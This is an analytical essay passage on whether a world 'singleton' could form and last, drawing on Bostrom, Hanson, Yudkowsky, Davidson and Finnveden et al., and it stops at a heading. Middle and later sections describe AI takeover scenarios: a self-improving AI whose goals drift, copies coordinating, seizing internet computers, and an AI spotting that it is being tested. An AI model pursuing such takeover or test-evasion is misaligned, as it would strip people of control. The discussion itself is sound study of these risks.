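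Colonists would also spend a lot of resources on tougher seeds. If a trillion ordinary seeds must leave for one to survive, halving the danger per light-year reduces the number to a million, so a colony would spend up to a million times as many resources on each seed. Colonists who preferred to stay and build something lasting could do so, but they would not be at the frontier. Those who fell behind but still shared the frontier colonists' values would hurry to catch up.

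But "burn up" overstates the damage. Hanson compares the colonists to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. They would ignore resources that support only slow growth, perhaps including most starlight and most of the mass of stars. He suggests that such a wave could have passed our part of space long ago without leaving obvious signs. Slower settlers could later use what remained, although a second wave moving at 79% of the speed of the first would, at any given time, have reached only about half the volume the first had.

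The prediction also depends on colonists making many short journeys. According to *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, long-distance colonisation would involve few generations, so competition might produce different strategies. Long-distance colonisation might also take little energy. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. Colonists would then have little need to burn resources, though rivals might still use far more energy if a tiny gain in speed decided who got a galaxy.

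If Hanson's model is right, a singleton must exist before the race begins. Once a spacecraft has left at nearly the speed of light, nobody can catch it to enforce a rule, so the singleton would have to control every launch. Hanson (2008) later wrote that our descendants' behaviour at the frontier depends on how strongly they coordinate during "a crucial era". Even perfect coordination among them wouldn't stop aliens from racing.

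### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* gives a more general reason to want global control. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The idea resembles Yudkowsky's repeated draws, except that the danger could come from any technology, not just a new AI.

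His main example begins with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He imagines that anyone could instead make one from a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Governments might close physics departments and confiscate windows, but the secret would get out eventually. Only a tiny fraction of people would want to destroy a city, but that could still be hundreds.

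The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has done enough to leave its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic condition has three features:

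- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing illegal things.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability, and a singleton could respond to each differently.

| Danger | Bostrom's example | Possible response by a singleton |
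|---|---|---|
| Small groups can cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make | Watch people closely enough to stop them |
| Powerful actors have a reason to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | Disarm the rivals |
| Many people each do slight damage that adds up | Much worse global warming | Tax or ban the activity everywhere |
| A technology has a hidden risk | A physics experiment that accidentally destroys the Earth | Study the risk for longer before going ahead |

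Preventing the first kind takes good policing, with or without a world government. Two hundred states could do it if every one of them policed perfectly. But if one state neglected the job, all the others would be in danger, so they would want someone to check on it and overrule it if necessary.

A singleton helps least with hidden risks, which Bostrom limits to cases where even well-coordinated parties would go ahead because they mistakenly thought the benefits were worth the risk. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to release about 6 megatons of energy, but it released 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium wouldn't contribute. A singleton could make that kind of mistake too, though no rival would be rushing it. Bostrom imagines that the first nuclear test had carried a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere, and that ruling this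 out would have taken ten years. The Americans might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Germany would get the bomb first.

Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. That seems fair, since nobody knows what technologies remain to be discovered. The hypothesis gives weaker support to a permanent singleton, because a vulnerability can end once people can afford good protection against it. Emergency powers might be enough until then, if whoever held them could be trusted to give them up.

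### All the eggs in one basket

Bostrom also lists the disadvantages of a singleton in the note that defines it. Smaller states can go bad too, but if a singleton does, the whole civilisation goes bad.

A bad singleton would be free of several checks that currently limit the damage a bad state can do. If a state ruins its economy, its competitors may overtake it. Other states may invade or intervene. Its people can leave, as about three million East Germans did before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. Foreign technology and science eventually get in, and a more successful society next door can inspire reform or revolution.

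A good singleton could reduce the danger of a single point of failure by keeping a variety of societies within its borders. If one of them failed, its people could move to another or copy it. This wouldn't help if the singleton itself went bad, because it could abolish those societies. Bostrom also mentions the burden of extra bureaucracy and the danger of war if somebody tries to create a singleton by force, although trying to prevent one could be dangerous too.

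Suppose any self-governing society, or polity, has a 10% chance of turning bad. The world could have one polity that rules everyone, or ten independent ones of equal size.

| | One polity | Ten independent polities |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that everyone lives under a bad polity | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Chance that at least some people do | 10% | 65% |
| Expected share of people who do | 10% | 10% |

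Someone who most fears losing everything should prefer ten polities, since at least one decent civilisation would almost certainly survive. A single polity is better for someone who cannot accept an atrocity anywhere, because it gives a 90% chance that nobody lives under a bad polity. The expected share of victims is the same either way, as with the hell polises.

The table leaves out the arguments on both sides. Ten polities might destroy one another by failing to cooperate, but they might also rescue people from bad neighbours. Suppose the usual correctives save half the people who would otherwise live under bad polities. If there is no shared catastrophe, 95% of people can then expect to live well, compared with 90% under a singleton. Ten polities are therefore better on average only if the chance of a catastrophe that ruins them all is below about 5%. If the correctives save only a tenth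 of those people, the threshold falls to about 1%. Nobody knows the real values well enough to say whether the chance of catastrophe is above or below the threshold.

The chance of a singleton turning bad might also be higher than 10%. Forethought notes that people likely to become world dictators are also more likely to be sadists, narcissists or psychopaths. The people competing to control a superintelligence might have those traits even if the machine itself doesn't.

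The polities may not be independent, since they could all run copies of the same faulty AI and go bad together. If attacking is easy enough for the first bad polity to conquer the others, the 65% chance that at least one goes bad becomes a 65% chance that everyone lives under a bad one.

### A lasting advantage for defence

How much damage one bad polity can do depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether attacking takes fewer resources than defending at a given level of technology. This balance has shifted in the past, as when new weapons overcame the castles and trenches that had favoured defenders. Forethought suggests that advanced technology could give defenders an extreme and lasting advantage, particularly if they hold whole star systems.

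In such a world, a surprise attack would be pointless, and even weak states could remain independent. Bostrom's second premise would matter much less for arms races, since countries could stay safe without trusting one another. But defence would not solve every coordination problem. A perfectly defended country could still warm everyone's climate, and outsiders could not rescue the people in Yudkowsky's hell polis.

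If nobody can ever take a star system from its owner, the first owner may keep it for good, which could give the powers more reason to race for unclaimed territory. They could avoid the race by agreeing in advance how to divide the territory, but the agreement would need enforcing before anyone left.

Writers disagree about whether independent powers could live peacefully in space. An essay in the science magazine Nautilus uses evolutionary biology and international relations theory to argue that colonisation could make human annihilation more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the philosopher Phil Torres, calls his "Hobbesian picture" of space, in which powers with no common ruler live in fear of each other, "largely flawed and unpersuasive". The dispute is hard to settle because nobody knows whether attackers or defenders would have the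 advantage between societies light-years apart.

### Treaties that machines enforce

Countries could also cooperate through treaties that neither side can break. Forethought describes how two countries might train an AI to understand a treaty and have the goal of enforcing it. Each country would then verify that all the military and police machines on both sides were loyal to the treaty. They would store copies of the original AI in several places and sometimes restart one to check that the versions in use hadn't drifted from their original goals.

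If A's president then ordered a forbidden weapon, A's own machines would not build it. This would remove the option to build, which is better than punishing a country after it has cheated.

Verification is the hard part because inspectors would have to infer an AI's goals from its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Forethought claims only that future advances would make this possible in principle. If the inspectors were wrong, both countries would have given their armies to a machine with unknown goals. The inspectors would also have to find every machine, because one hidden factory could be enough to win a war.

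A treaty that banned a single weapon would be an alternative to a singleton. If it left both countries to tax, govern and compete as before, their citizens could still emigrate or copy a better idea from the other country. But a treaty meant to stop every possible black ball would have to cover laboratories, factories and computers everywhere, including in countries that hadn't signed. If nobody could leave it, it would be very close to the permanent alliance that Bostrom counts as a singleton.

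### Trade between moral views

A world with many powers might also get more of what different people value. Ord's *Moral Trade* describes exchanges that leave both parties thinking that the world is better or that they have better met their moral obligations. *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) gives the example of Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who cares a lot about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both are pleased.

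They think the gains from bargaining could be enormous in the far future. Suppose most people want a pleasant society like the best of today's, while a minority wants as much total happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and both would get almost everything they wanted. Groups could also share the same resources. For example, if one group values happiness and another values wisdom, they could create minds that are both very happy and very wise. Superintelligent negotiators could find such bargains with little effort and might write contracts that nobody could break.

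Some views are hard to combine. If two groups each want as many galaxies as possible for worshipping different gods, neither has much to offer the other. Threats are a larger danger. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he gives her what she wants. Even a few such threats, if carried out, could ruin the future. If suffering counts 19 times as heavily as the happiness that the same resources could produce, using 5% of all resources to carry out threats would cancel out the happiness produced with the other 95%.

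Losing these gains is a strong objection to a dictator who controls everything, because he has no need to trade with anyone, but it is a weaker objection to singletons in general. Trade requires many owners, but they don't need their own armies, so a singleton could protect property, enforce contracts and ban threats. *Convergence and Compromise* gives less reason for hope about banning threats, since it leaves open whether everyone would accept a legal system able to stop them, and whether that system would be stable. Even a democratic singleton could prevent valuable trades if the majority banned something it cared little about but a minority valued highly.

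## Whether a singleton would form

These advantages and disadvantages only matter if a singleton forms. Bostrom calls the singleton hypothesis an open question but thinks it "more likely true than not". That is a fairly cautious claim, because the hypothesis is broad and has no deadline. For example, if a singleton had a 1% chance of forming each century and would never fall once formed, the chance that one exists would pass 50% after 69 centuries.

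The calculation changes if the opportunity can close, as it probably would once independent colonists had left for other stars.

### Bostrom's reasons

Bostrom's first reason is the historical trend toward larger political units. Hunter-gatherer bands gave way to chiefdoms, then city-states, then nation states, and now there are also regional alliances and international institutions. If the trend continues, it ends with a single unit.

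Political units have grown larger over the past ten thousand years, but the trend is much less clear recently. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up. The last merger would also differ from earlier ones. A village that joined a kingdom got protection from other kingdoms, but the last two blocs on Earth would have no third bloc to fear, and each would have to conquer or join the power it was defending itself against.

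He also expects new technology to help, including surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, better communications and AI. Most of these make it easier to keep territory than to win it. If two rival states both get perfect lie detectors, each has more loyal generals, but the world still has two powers. The detectors would do more to help a singleton form if the rivals used them on each other, because a president could then prove that she had no secret weapons programme.

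Bostrom thinks that as more of life moves online, cryptography may make it harder to form a singleton that relies on strong central control, presumably because people could organise and trade without the authorities reading their messages. Encryption would do little to stop a singleton from forming through the spread of a moral code. It would also matter less once people were uploads, since it wouldn't stop an operator from pausing or deleting them.

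A catastrophe might make people want a singleton. Bostrom points out that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, and suggests that a war with weapons of mass destruction could have a similar effect. But the League failed to prevent the Second World War, and five countries can veto any action by the UN Security Council. Both bodies left the strongest states independent, which a singleton cannot do. A worse disaster might push people further towards a singleton, or leave nobody able to organise one. Bostrom also allows that "enlightened resistance" could make a singleton less likely if the singleton's risks outweighed its benefits.

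His remaining reason is that one group might get so far ahead in AI or nanotechnology that it could stop everyone else from catching up. This wouldn't require a ten-thousand-year historical trend to continue or most people to agree. Most of the later argument has been about this possibility.

### How long a lead has to be

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead large enough for complete world domination. Whether a project gets one depends largely on how its lead compares with the length of the takeoff, the period in which machine intelligence goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, says Bostrom classes a takeoff as slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days.

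The speed of the takeoff depends on how much skilled effort goes into improving the system, divided by how hard the system is to improve. After what Bostrom calls the crossover, most of that effort comes from the AI itself. Each improvement then adds to the effort behind the next one, so the takeoff speeds up unless improvements get harder just as quickly.

According to KatjaGrace, Bostrom found that leading projects have typically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Many projects would therefore go through a slow takeoff at the same time, while a fast takeoff could finish before the second project began its own.

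The table shows what a three-month lead is worth when both projects improve at the same rate.

| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage over a rival 13 weeks behind |
|---|---|
| Year | 1.19 times |
| Month | 8 times |
| Week | 8,192 times |

If capability doubles every year, the leader is 19% more capable than its rival, which could make up the difference with more computers or a few allies. If it doubles every week, the leader is thousands of times as capable, assuming that a single number can measure capability at all.

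But the rival will have an equally good system 13 weeks later. If progress then stops at some natural limit, the two end up equal. The leader can form a singleton only by using its lead to stop the others, perhaps by disabling their computers.

People don't always take an opportunity to form a singleton, but Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be more likely to do so than a human group. One reason, given by a commenter on KatjaGrace's post, is that a government would probably refuse a gamble with a 50% chance of ruling the world and a 50% chance of destruction, while a machine that cared only about its expected share of the universe might accept it.

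In a guest contribution to the same post, Christiano argued that small groups rarely get this far. New technologies usually spread, because their inventors earn more by selling them than by hoarding them. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considered conceivable but unlikely. Caleiro replied that the team could instead overpower the world's armies, or steal faster than others could produce. Christiano thought it more likely that governments would confiscate the assets of a firm that became so dominant.

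Both replies depend on how quickly the change happens. Governments could seize a firm's computers if they had a year to notice what was happening, but probably not in a week. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* identifies a very rapid takeoff as Bostrom's main argument for a decisive advantage.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

The argument about sudden takeoffs is older than Bostrom's book. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about it in 2008. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.

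Hanson begins with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools, use them to make better tools, and keep going in secret until it can take over most industries. He asks why anyone should invest in it. Tools have always helped to improve other tools, but he counts only three bursts of such improvement in human history that greatly changed how fast the world economy grew.

Hanson's real example is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build a rapidly improving set of computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand professionals. The team had skill, foresight and a plan for improving its own tools, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubts that a visit to the future would have helped the team much, because useful tools need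 thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of makers and users.

Hanson lists conditions that keep competitors from getting far ahead of one another, such as information leaks, shared standards, and firms that need one another's products. He thinks farming and industry spread more evenly than earlier breakthroughs because information leaked much more easily by then. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes a later version of the scenario Hanson rejects, in which a small team with tiny resources finds one big innovation in AI design. Hanson had worked in AI for nine years and said he never saw one reasonable design do hugely better than another.

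Yudkowsky replies that Engelbart's tools, such as the mouse, helped engineers work a little faster but didn't improve the brains that were designing the tools. An AI that rewrites its own code would be improving its own ability to make further improvements. Yudkowsky calls this "recursivity" and thinks it helps explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. An AI could also seize poorly defended computers across the internet and then defend them against other AIs, so the first AI to do this might gain resources that later ones couldn't get.

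In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky adds an argument about speed. A processor running at two billion cycles a second completes about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and 10¹⁹ in a century. He considers that a narrow range and sees no obvious reason why a machine's self-improvement should take a length of time that people find comfortable. He says that even two years would be fast enough for his argument. Hanson objected that if people noticed the AI after the first year, they would have another year to destroy it. A commenter replied that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but not unheard of.

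Hanson has been right about a good deal since then. The leading systems have come from large organisations that have enormous budgets and copy one another's methods. Yudkowsky was closer on the design of minds, because general learning methods have replaced many hand-built programs. The central dispute is still open. Hanson's evidence comes from tools that people improved, so he has to assume that machines which improve themselves will need just as much outside help. Yudkowsky has to assume that one project's machine can replace the thousands of small insights that used to come from everyone else.

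### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A country already has factories, laboratories and millions of workers, so much of Hanson's objection to small teams doesn't apply to it. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone.

When two economies grow at the same percentage rate, their relative size never changes. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can spend its output on more workers, who produce more output, and growth might get faster and faster. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

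*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, *t* is the time since then, and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so larger economies grow faster.

Suppose A starts with 60% of world output and B with 40%, and that they neither trade nor copy each other. If A's growth starts at 3.3% a year, B's starts at 2.2%. A has 67% of world output after 15 years, 86% after 27, and 98% a few months before the end of year 30, when the formula makes its output infinite. Physical limits would slow A's growth before then, but A would already be far ahead. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth very much.

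Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries that produce the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc would therefore need to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the leader in AI might reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. A similar rise in US output relative to everyone else's would bring the US share to about 70%.

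No country makes everything it needs, however. Advanced computer chips depend on suppliers around the world, so a sudden break with them would hurt the leader too. But if the break cut every country's output by two thirds, the leader's share of world output would stay the same. The leader could also separate gradually, or threaten a break to get better terms.

Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection to the idea that the leading country could outgrow the rest. Lagging countries can adopt inventions made elsewhere, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. The leader's companies would also want to sell abroad. An American AI might teach German workers to build advanced robots in existing German factories, which would give Germany the robots too. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably still outgrow the others, but only through a large, well-coordinated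 effort to keep its technology to itself.

He thinks the United States and its allies are most likely to make such an effort, by extending their existing limits on chip exports to authoritarian countries. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) quotes President Trump declaring that America will win the AI race. But a government that wants to win may still be unwilling to block profitable exports for years, and the companies losing the sales would object.

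A commenter on the LessWrong version of *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thought that leaks would mostly stop once AIs did the research, because no human would know the important secrets and spies would have nobody to bribe. With a head start of years, or perhaps only months, even a small nation might then outgrow every other country, unless others attacked it or cut off its trade. Such secrecy is plausible for designs that exist only inside a data centre, but a rival could still study a robot's design by buying one and taking it apart.

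Allies also have to worry that their own coalition will split. If 51 out of 100 equal partners leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and a single country wouldn't have this problem because its government could stop a region from breaking away.

A country that outgrew the rest of the world wouldn't necessarily rule it, because a rival with 1% of world output and a few nuclear submarines would still be a threat unless the leader could stop its missiles. The leader's advantage might also be temporary, since the others would catch up once there was nothing left to invent. The leader could prevent this by claiming the rest of the Solar System while it was ahead. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever collected the rest would be far richer than everyone else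 combined. Even if each country could claim only in proportion to its economy, a leader with 90% of world output would get 90% of the new resources.

Davidson also considers a single company. If it owned a trillion dollars' worth of machines that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than his estimate of $400 trillion for the rest of the world. With a doubling time of one year, his original estimate for the period just after human-level AI, overtaking the rest of the world would take almost nine years, and the company would have to keep its monopoly on advanced AI throughout. He later came to think faster doubling was more plausible.

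MacAskill is more confident about countries. In his Forethought essay, he expects an intelligence explosion to make one country or alliance far more powerful than all the others, because growth would be so fast that even a small lead could soon become decisive. That follows if rivals have to invent everything themselves, but Davidson's doubts about copying apply here too.

### Today's leads

Leads in AI are currently short. Epoch AI found that the lead on its capabilities index changed 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, were four months behind closed ones.

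MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that AI was improving as if the computing power used to train it grew more than thirtyfold each year. At that rate, a four-month lead is like having three times as much computing power, and a seven-week lead is like having 1.6 times as much. Leads of this size win customers, but they haven't brought anyone close to ruling the world. If capability doubled every week, a seven-week lead would be a 128-fold advantage, and a four-month lead would be an advantage of about 130,000-fold.

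Rivals also catch up partly because leaders show them how. Davidson's example is o1, an OpenAI model that works through problems at length before answering. He thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build, because it included a graph of how performance improved with extra computing. A company that expected to take over the world would have good reason to publish and sell nothing. It might also keep its best model private, in which case a ranking of released models wouldn't include it.

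The short leads make it less likely that one project would enter the intelligence explosion years ahead of anyone else. If several projects reached the same point within weeks of one another, the second and third would know roughly what the first was doing and would have some chance to copy it, sabotage it, or ask their governments to step in.

### Conquest, treaty, merger or accident

Conquest needs the largest lead. A commenter on KatjaGrace's post offered the precedents of Cortés and Pizarro, who each overthrew an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others replied that European diseases and large numbers of local allies accounted for much of their success. Another comparison is the early American nuclear monopoly. According to *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, von Neumann wanted to bomb the Soviet Union in 1947, before it had nuclear weapons. The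 United States held back, but the post suggests that a superintelligence might be able to change a foreign government without bloodshed, which would remove one reason for restraint. A country that expected to lose such a race would have to surrender or attack first, so an attempted conquest could start a war even if it never produced a singleton.

A treaty could work without anyone being far ahead, but the parties would need to be able to detect cheating. A country that breaks away from a shared nuclear programme has to build reactors and find uranium, but another commenter noted that one that breaks away from a shared AI project might only have to steal some thumb drives. It would still need computers to run what it stole, so inspectors might do better to count large data centres than to guard files.

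Gradual merging is the gentlest route and probably the slowest. The European Union's members have been merging parts of their governments for about seventy years, and a member can still leave, as Britain did in 2020. Merging at that pace is irrelevant if a takeoff lasts two years. This route is more plausible if AI develops slowly, or if defence is so strong that nobody can conquer anyone and countries have centuries to merge. In the second case, though, countries would have less reason to merge because they would already be safe alone.

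An AI could also take over without anyone intending it to. Yudkowsky considered this the default outcome of a rapid takeoff. In his scenario, researchers build a self-improving AI that they don't fully understand. Its early changes to itself make it more capable but may also accidentally alter its goals. Once it is intelligent enough to protect its goals from further change, it keeps whatever goals it has at that point.

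The AI might not have to fight humanity openly. In a comment on KatjaGrace's post, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that a takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and somehow ending up in charge. But KatjaGrace points out that AIs could be far more capable than all of humanity without ruling it, if their many copies worked for different owners. To take over, the copies would have to act together, which would be easier if they shared the same unintended goals.

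This is the only one of the four routes to a singleton that doesn't require anyone to want one. Competition makes it more likely, because a project with a seven-week lead would risk losing that lead if it spent three months checking its AI's goals.

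## Whether it could last for millions of years

A singleton that lasted only as long as human governments usually do would matter much less than people hope or fear. Nazi Germany, which Hitler said would last a thousand years, fell after 12. A government with a 1% risk of collapse each year has an even chance of lasting 69 years. An even chance of lasting a million years would require a yearly risk of about one in 1.4 million.

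Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make such stability possible. By AGI they mean AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Their argument comes down to four premises:

1. An institution can store detailed values for as long as it likes without losing any of them.
2. Its builders can make AI systems that pursue those values.
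3. It can keep those systems from drifting away from the values as they learn.
4. If it starts out dominant, it can stop anyone or anything else from ending its rule.

If all four premises are true, the institution could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Finnveden and colleagues argue only that this is feasible, and say little about how likely anyone is to do it. They assume only roughly human-level AI, so their conclusion could hold without an intelligence explosion. They think the premises about storage and dominance are solid and the other two somewhat less certain. They are most confident about a few million years on Earth, because an institution willing to give up growth and new technology could stay as it is. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for even a trillion years.

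Finnveden and colleagues also argue that the main causes of past collapses could disappear. The Spanish and their local allies destroyed the Aztec empire, but a singleton would have no foreign rivals. The printing press helped Protestantism spread, but new technology would stop disrupting people's values once there was nothing major left to invent. Dictators die and their successors have different aims, whereas software need not age. However, they cite an analysis by Sandberg suggesting that curing ageing alone would keep the average dictator in power only about four years longer.

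A singleton wouldn't have to be this stable from the beginning. Forethought describes a world government that is secure for ten years, uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. Seventeen such periods add up to more than a million years. If the government had a 90% chance of surviving each period, it would have a 17% chance of surviving them all. If its risk of failure started at 10% and halved with each period, that chance would be 81%. So a government with a decent chance of lasting a decade might also have a decent chance of lasting a million years, if it kept getting better at staying in power.

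### Storing values without loss

Writing preserves some of what people thought, but not enough to answer new questions. Nobody can find out what the people who wrote the Bible would have said about uploading, for example. The founders of an institution could save copies of themselves as uploads, which could answer such questions, or they could spend a long time discussing hard cases with an AI that would remember what they meant.

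Stored minds are files, and files get damaged, for example when a cosmic ray turns a 1 into a 0. Digital error correction stores extra information that lets a computer reconstruct the damaged part. In the simplest version, the computer keeps several copies of each bit and uses the majority value.

If each copy independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a majority of three copies is wrong only when at least two of them are:

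3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

| Copies | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million |

Each extra pair of copies makes a wrong majority about thirty times less likely, so the error rate falls exponentially with the number of copies, while the resources needed rise only in proportion to it.

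Real hardware is far more reliable than this. A bit in ordinary computer memory has roughly a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any given day. If a computer stored one copy of a petabyte (a million gigabytes) at that error rate for a billion years, almost every bit would flip at least once. If it stored three copies and compared and repaired them daily, about two million bits would end up wrong. With five copies, there would be only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of a single wrong bit. Other error-correcting codes need much less extra storage than plain repetition. All of this requires somebody to keep replacing worn-out hardware, since a disk left in a vault for a billion years would lose its data however many copies it held.

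Voting works only if the copies fail independently. A meteor that hits the computer would destroy all five copies at once, so the institution should also keep its data at several distant sites. If it had five sites, each with a 0.1% chance of being destroyed by a disaster on any day, and it rebuilt lost sites within a day, the chance of losing all five at once in a billion years would be about 0.04%. Five copies at each of five sites take 25 times the storage. That would be a serious burden for all of a civilisation's data, but not for just a constitution and a few minds.

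A mind that is running also has to calculate correctly. The institution could split a calculation into steps, run each step on several machines, and pass on the most common answer. A longer calculation has more steps that could go wrong, so each step has to be more reliable. The chance of error at each step falls exponentially with the number of machines, so a calculation with *w* steps needs a number of machines per step proportional to log *w*. Going from a million steps to a trillion only doubles that number. The total work is therefore proportional to *w* log *w* instead of *w*, a result that goes back to von Neumann in 1952.

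### Building machines that share the values

Stored values have no effect unless something acts on them. Researchers call the problem of making an advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its builders intend the alignment problem, and nobody yet knows how to solve it. Finnveden and colleagues think that a dominant institution seeking stability would have an easier version of this problem. It could ban rival AIs, so its own wouldn't have to be fast or cheap, and it could spend as long as it liked studying how its AIs think.

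The AI's values wouldn't have to match the founders' exactly either. Human rulers pass on their values imperfectly at every succession. If each generation kept 99% of what its parents valued, only 37% would be left after 100 generations, or roughly 3,000 years. An AI that began with 90% of the founders' values and never handed over power would preserve far more of them.

A superintelligent administrator would be harder to align than the human-level systems Finnveden and colleagues have in mind. Testers at least as capable as an AI can spot flaws in a test that might reveal to the AI that it is being tested, and can recognise actions that would harm the institution. Human testers might not be able to do either with a Sysop. The institution could instead govern through many human-level AIs, or improve its AIs in small steps and have many testers check each slightly stronger model. If people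 build powerful AIs without solving alignment, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AIs to end up in control of the world, rather than the world carrying on as it is now.

### Drift from correct learning

Error correction keeps a file from changing by accident, but it doesn't stop value drift, an unintended change of goals over time, because a mind's values can change even when its hardware works perfectly.

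Suppose the Sysop has a rule against torturing minds. Somebody asks whether the rule covers a game character that screams but feels nothing, and the Sysop sensibly decides that it doesn't. It then has to decide about a slightly more complicated character, and then another. After ten thousand such decisions, each reasonable given the last, its idea of a mind might exclude beings that its builders would certainly have wanted to protect. Error correction would preserve the new idea as faithfully as the old one, because the computer has made no errors.

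An AI might avoid value drift if its goals were stored in a separate file that learning didn't change. But humans, the only general intelligence anyone has been able to study, seem to store their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking. If AIs turn out to be similar, new experience could change their values too.

The main remedy is to consult a stored copy of the AI that hasn't had the experience. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines a dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution indefinitely. It trains an AI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then gives the AI control of the army and police, or builds military and police machines that obey it. Like the two countries in the treaty example, it keeps copies of the original AI and periodically restarts one to check on the working versions. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts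 of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

The ghosts of Madison and Hamilton would also have disagreed with each other. In 1791, two years after the Constitution took effect, the two men differed over whether it allowed Congress to create a national bank, which was a fairly ordinary question. An institution that relied on stored founders would need a rule for settling disagreements between them, and it would be safer to choose the rule before anyone knew which cases would come up.

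A stored judge must also learn enough about the present to understand the question, and whoever explains it can influence the answer. Finnveden and colleagues suggest waking several copies, briefing them in different ways, letting some advise on how to brief the others, and then having them all discuss the case. AIs that do routine work could be reset often to a well-tested state. Those whose jobs need years of accumulated knowledge couldn't be reset as often, so supervisors who know less about the details would check their work and block anything catastrophic.

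Votes among copies with different histories can remove random drift, for the same reason that they remove random errors in memory. If each of 101 judges had an independent 10% chance of drifting, a majority would almost never drift together. But if an argument persuades every judge who hears it, all 101 will change their minds. To guard against this, an institution could train simple systems to recognise the argument and keep it away from the judges. It could go further and forbid philosophy, or stop all technological and social change so that no new questions came up.

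Sometimes the world changes so much that an old concept no longer fits it. A constitution written before uploading might forbid killing without making clear whether that includes deleting a copy whose backup is a minute old. A stored founder could explain the rule's purpose, but might never have had an opinion about backups. An opinion the founder forms now may be a good one, but it isn't something the institution has preserved. Finnveden and colleagues think these methods would probably let an institution get rid of nearly all the internal drift it wanted to, though they don't claim to have ruled out every source of drift. That seems reasonable for an institution willing to keep its views fixed, but more doubtful for one that wants to go on learning, since it has to tell drift apart from better understanding.

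Using minds in this way could be cruel. If the judge is conscious, the institution may wake it a million times, each time letting it live for a week before deleting it. Tests of a digital human's real motives could be worse. Finnveden and colleagues describe how testers might hold thousands of conversations with copies under stress or on drugs, or leave some copies in strange environments for years. A founder might agree to this in advance, but a copy that later changed its mind would seem to have drifted, which would give the institution a reason to replace it with one that hadn't.

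### Threats from outside

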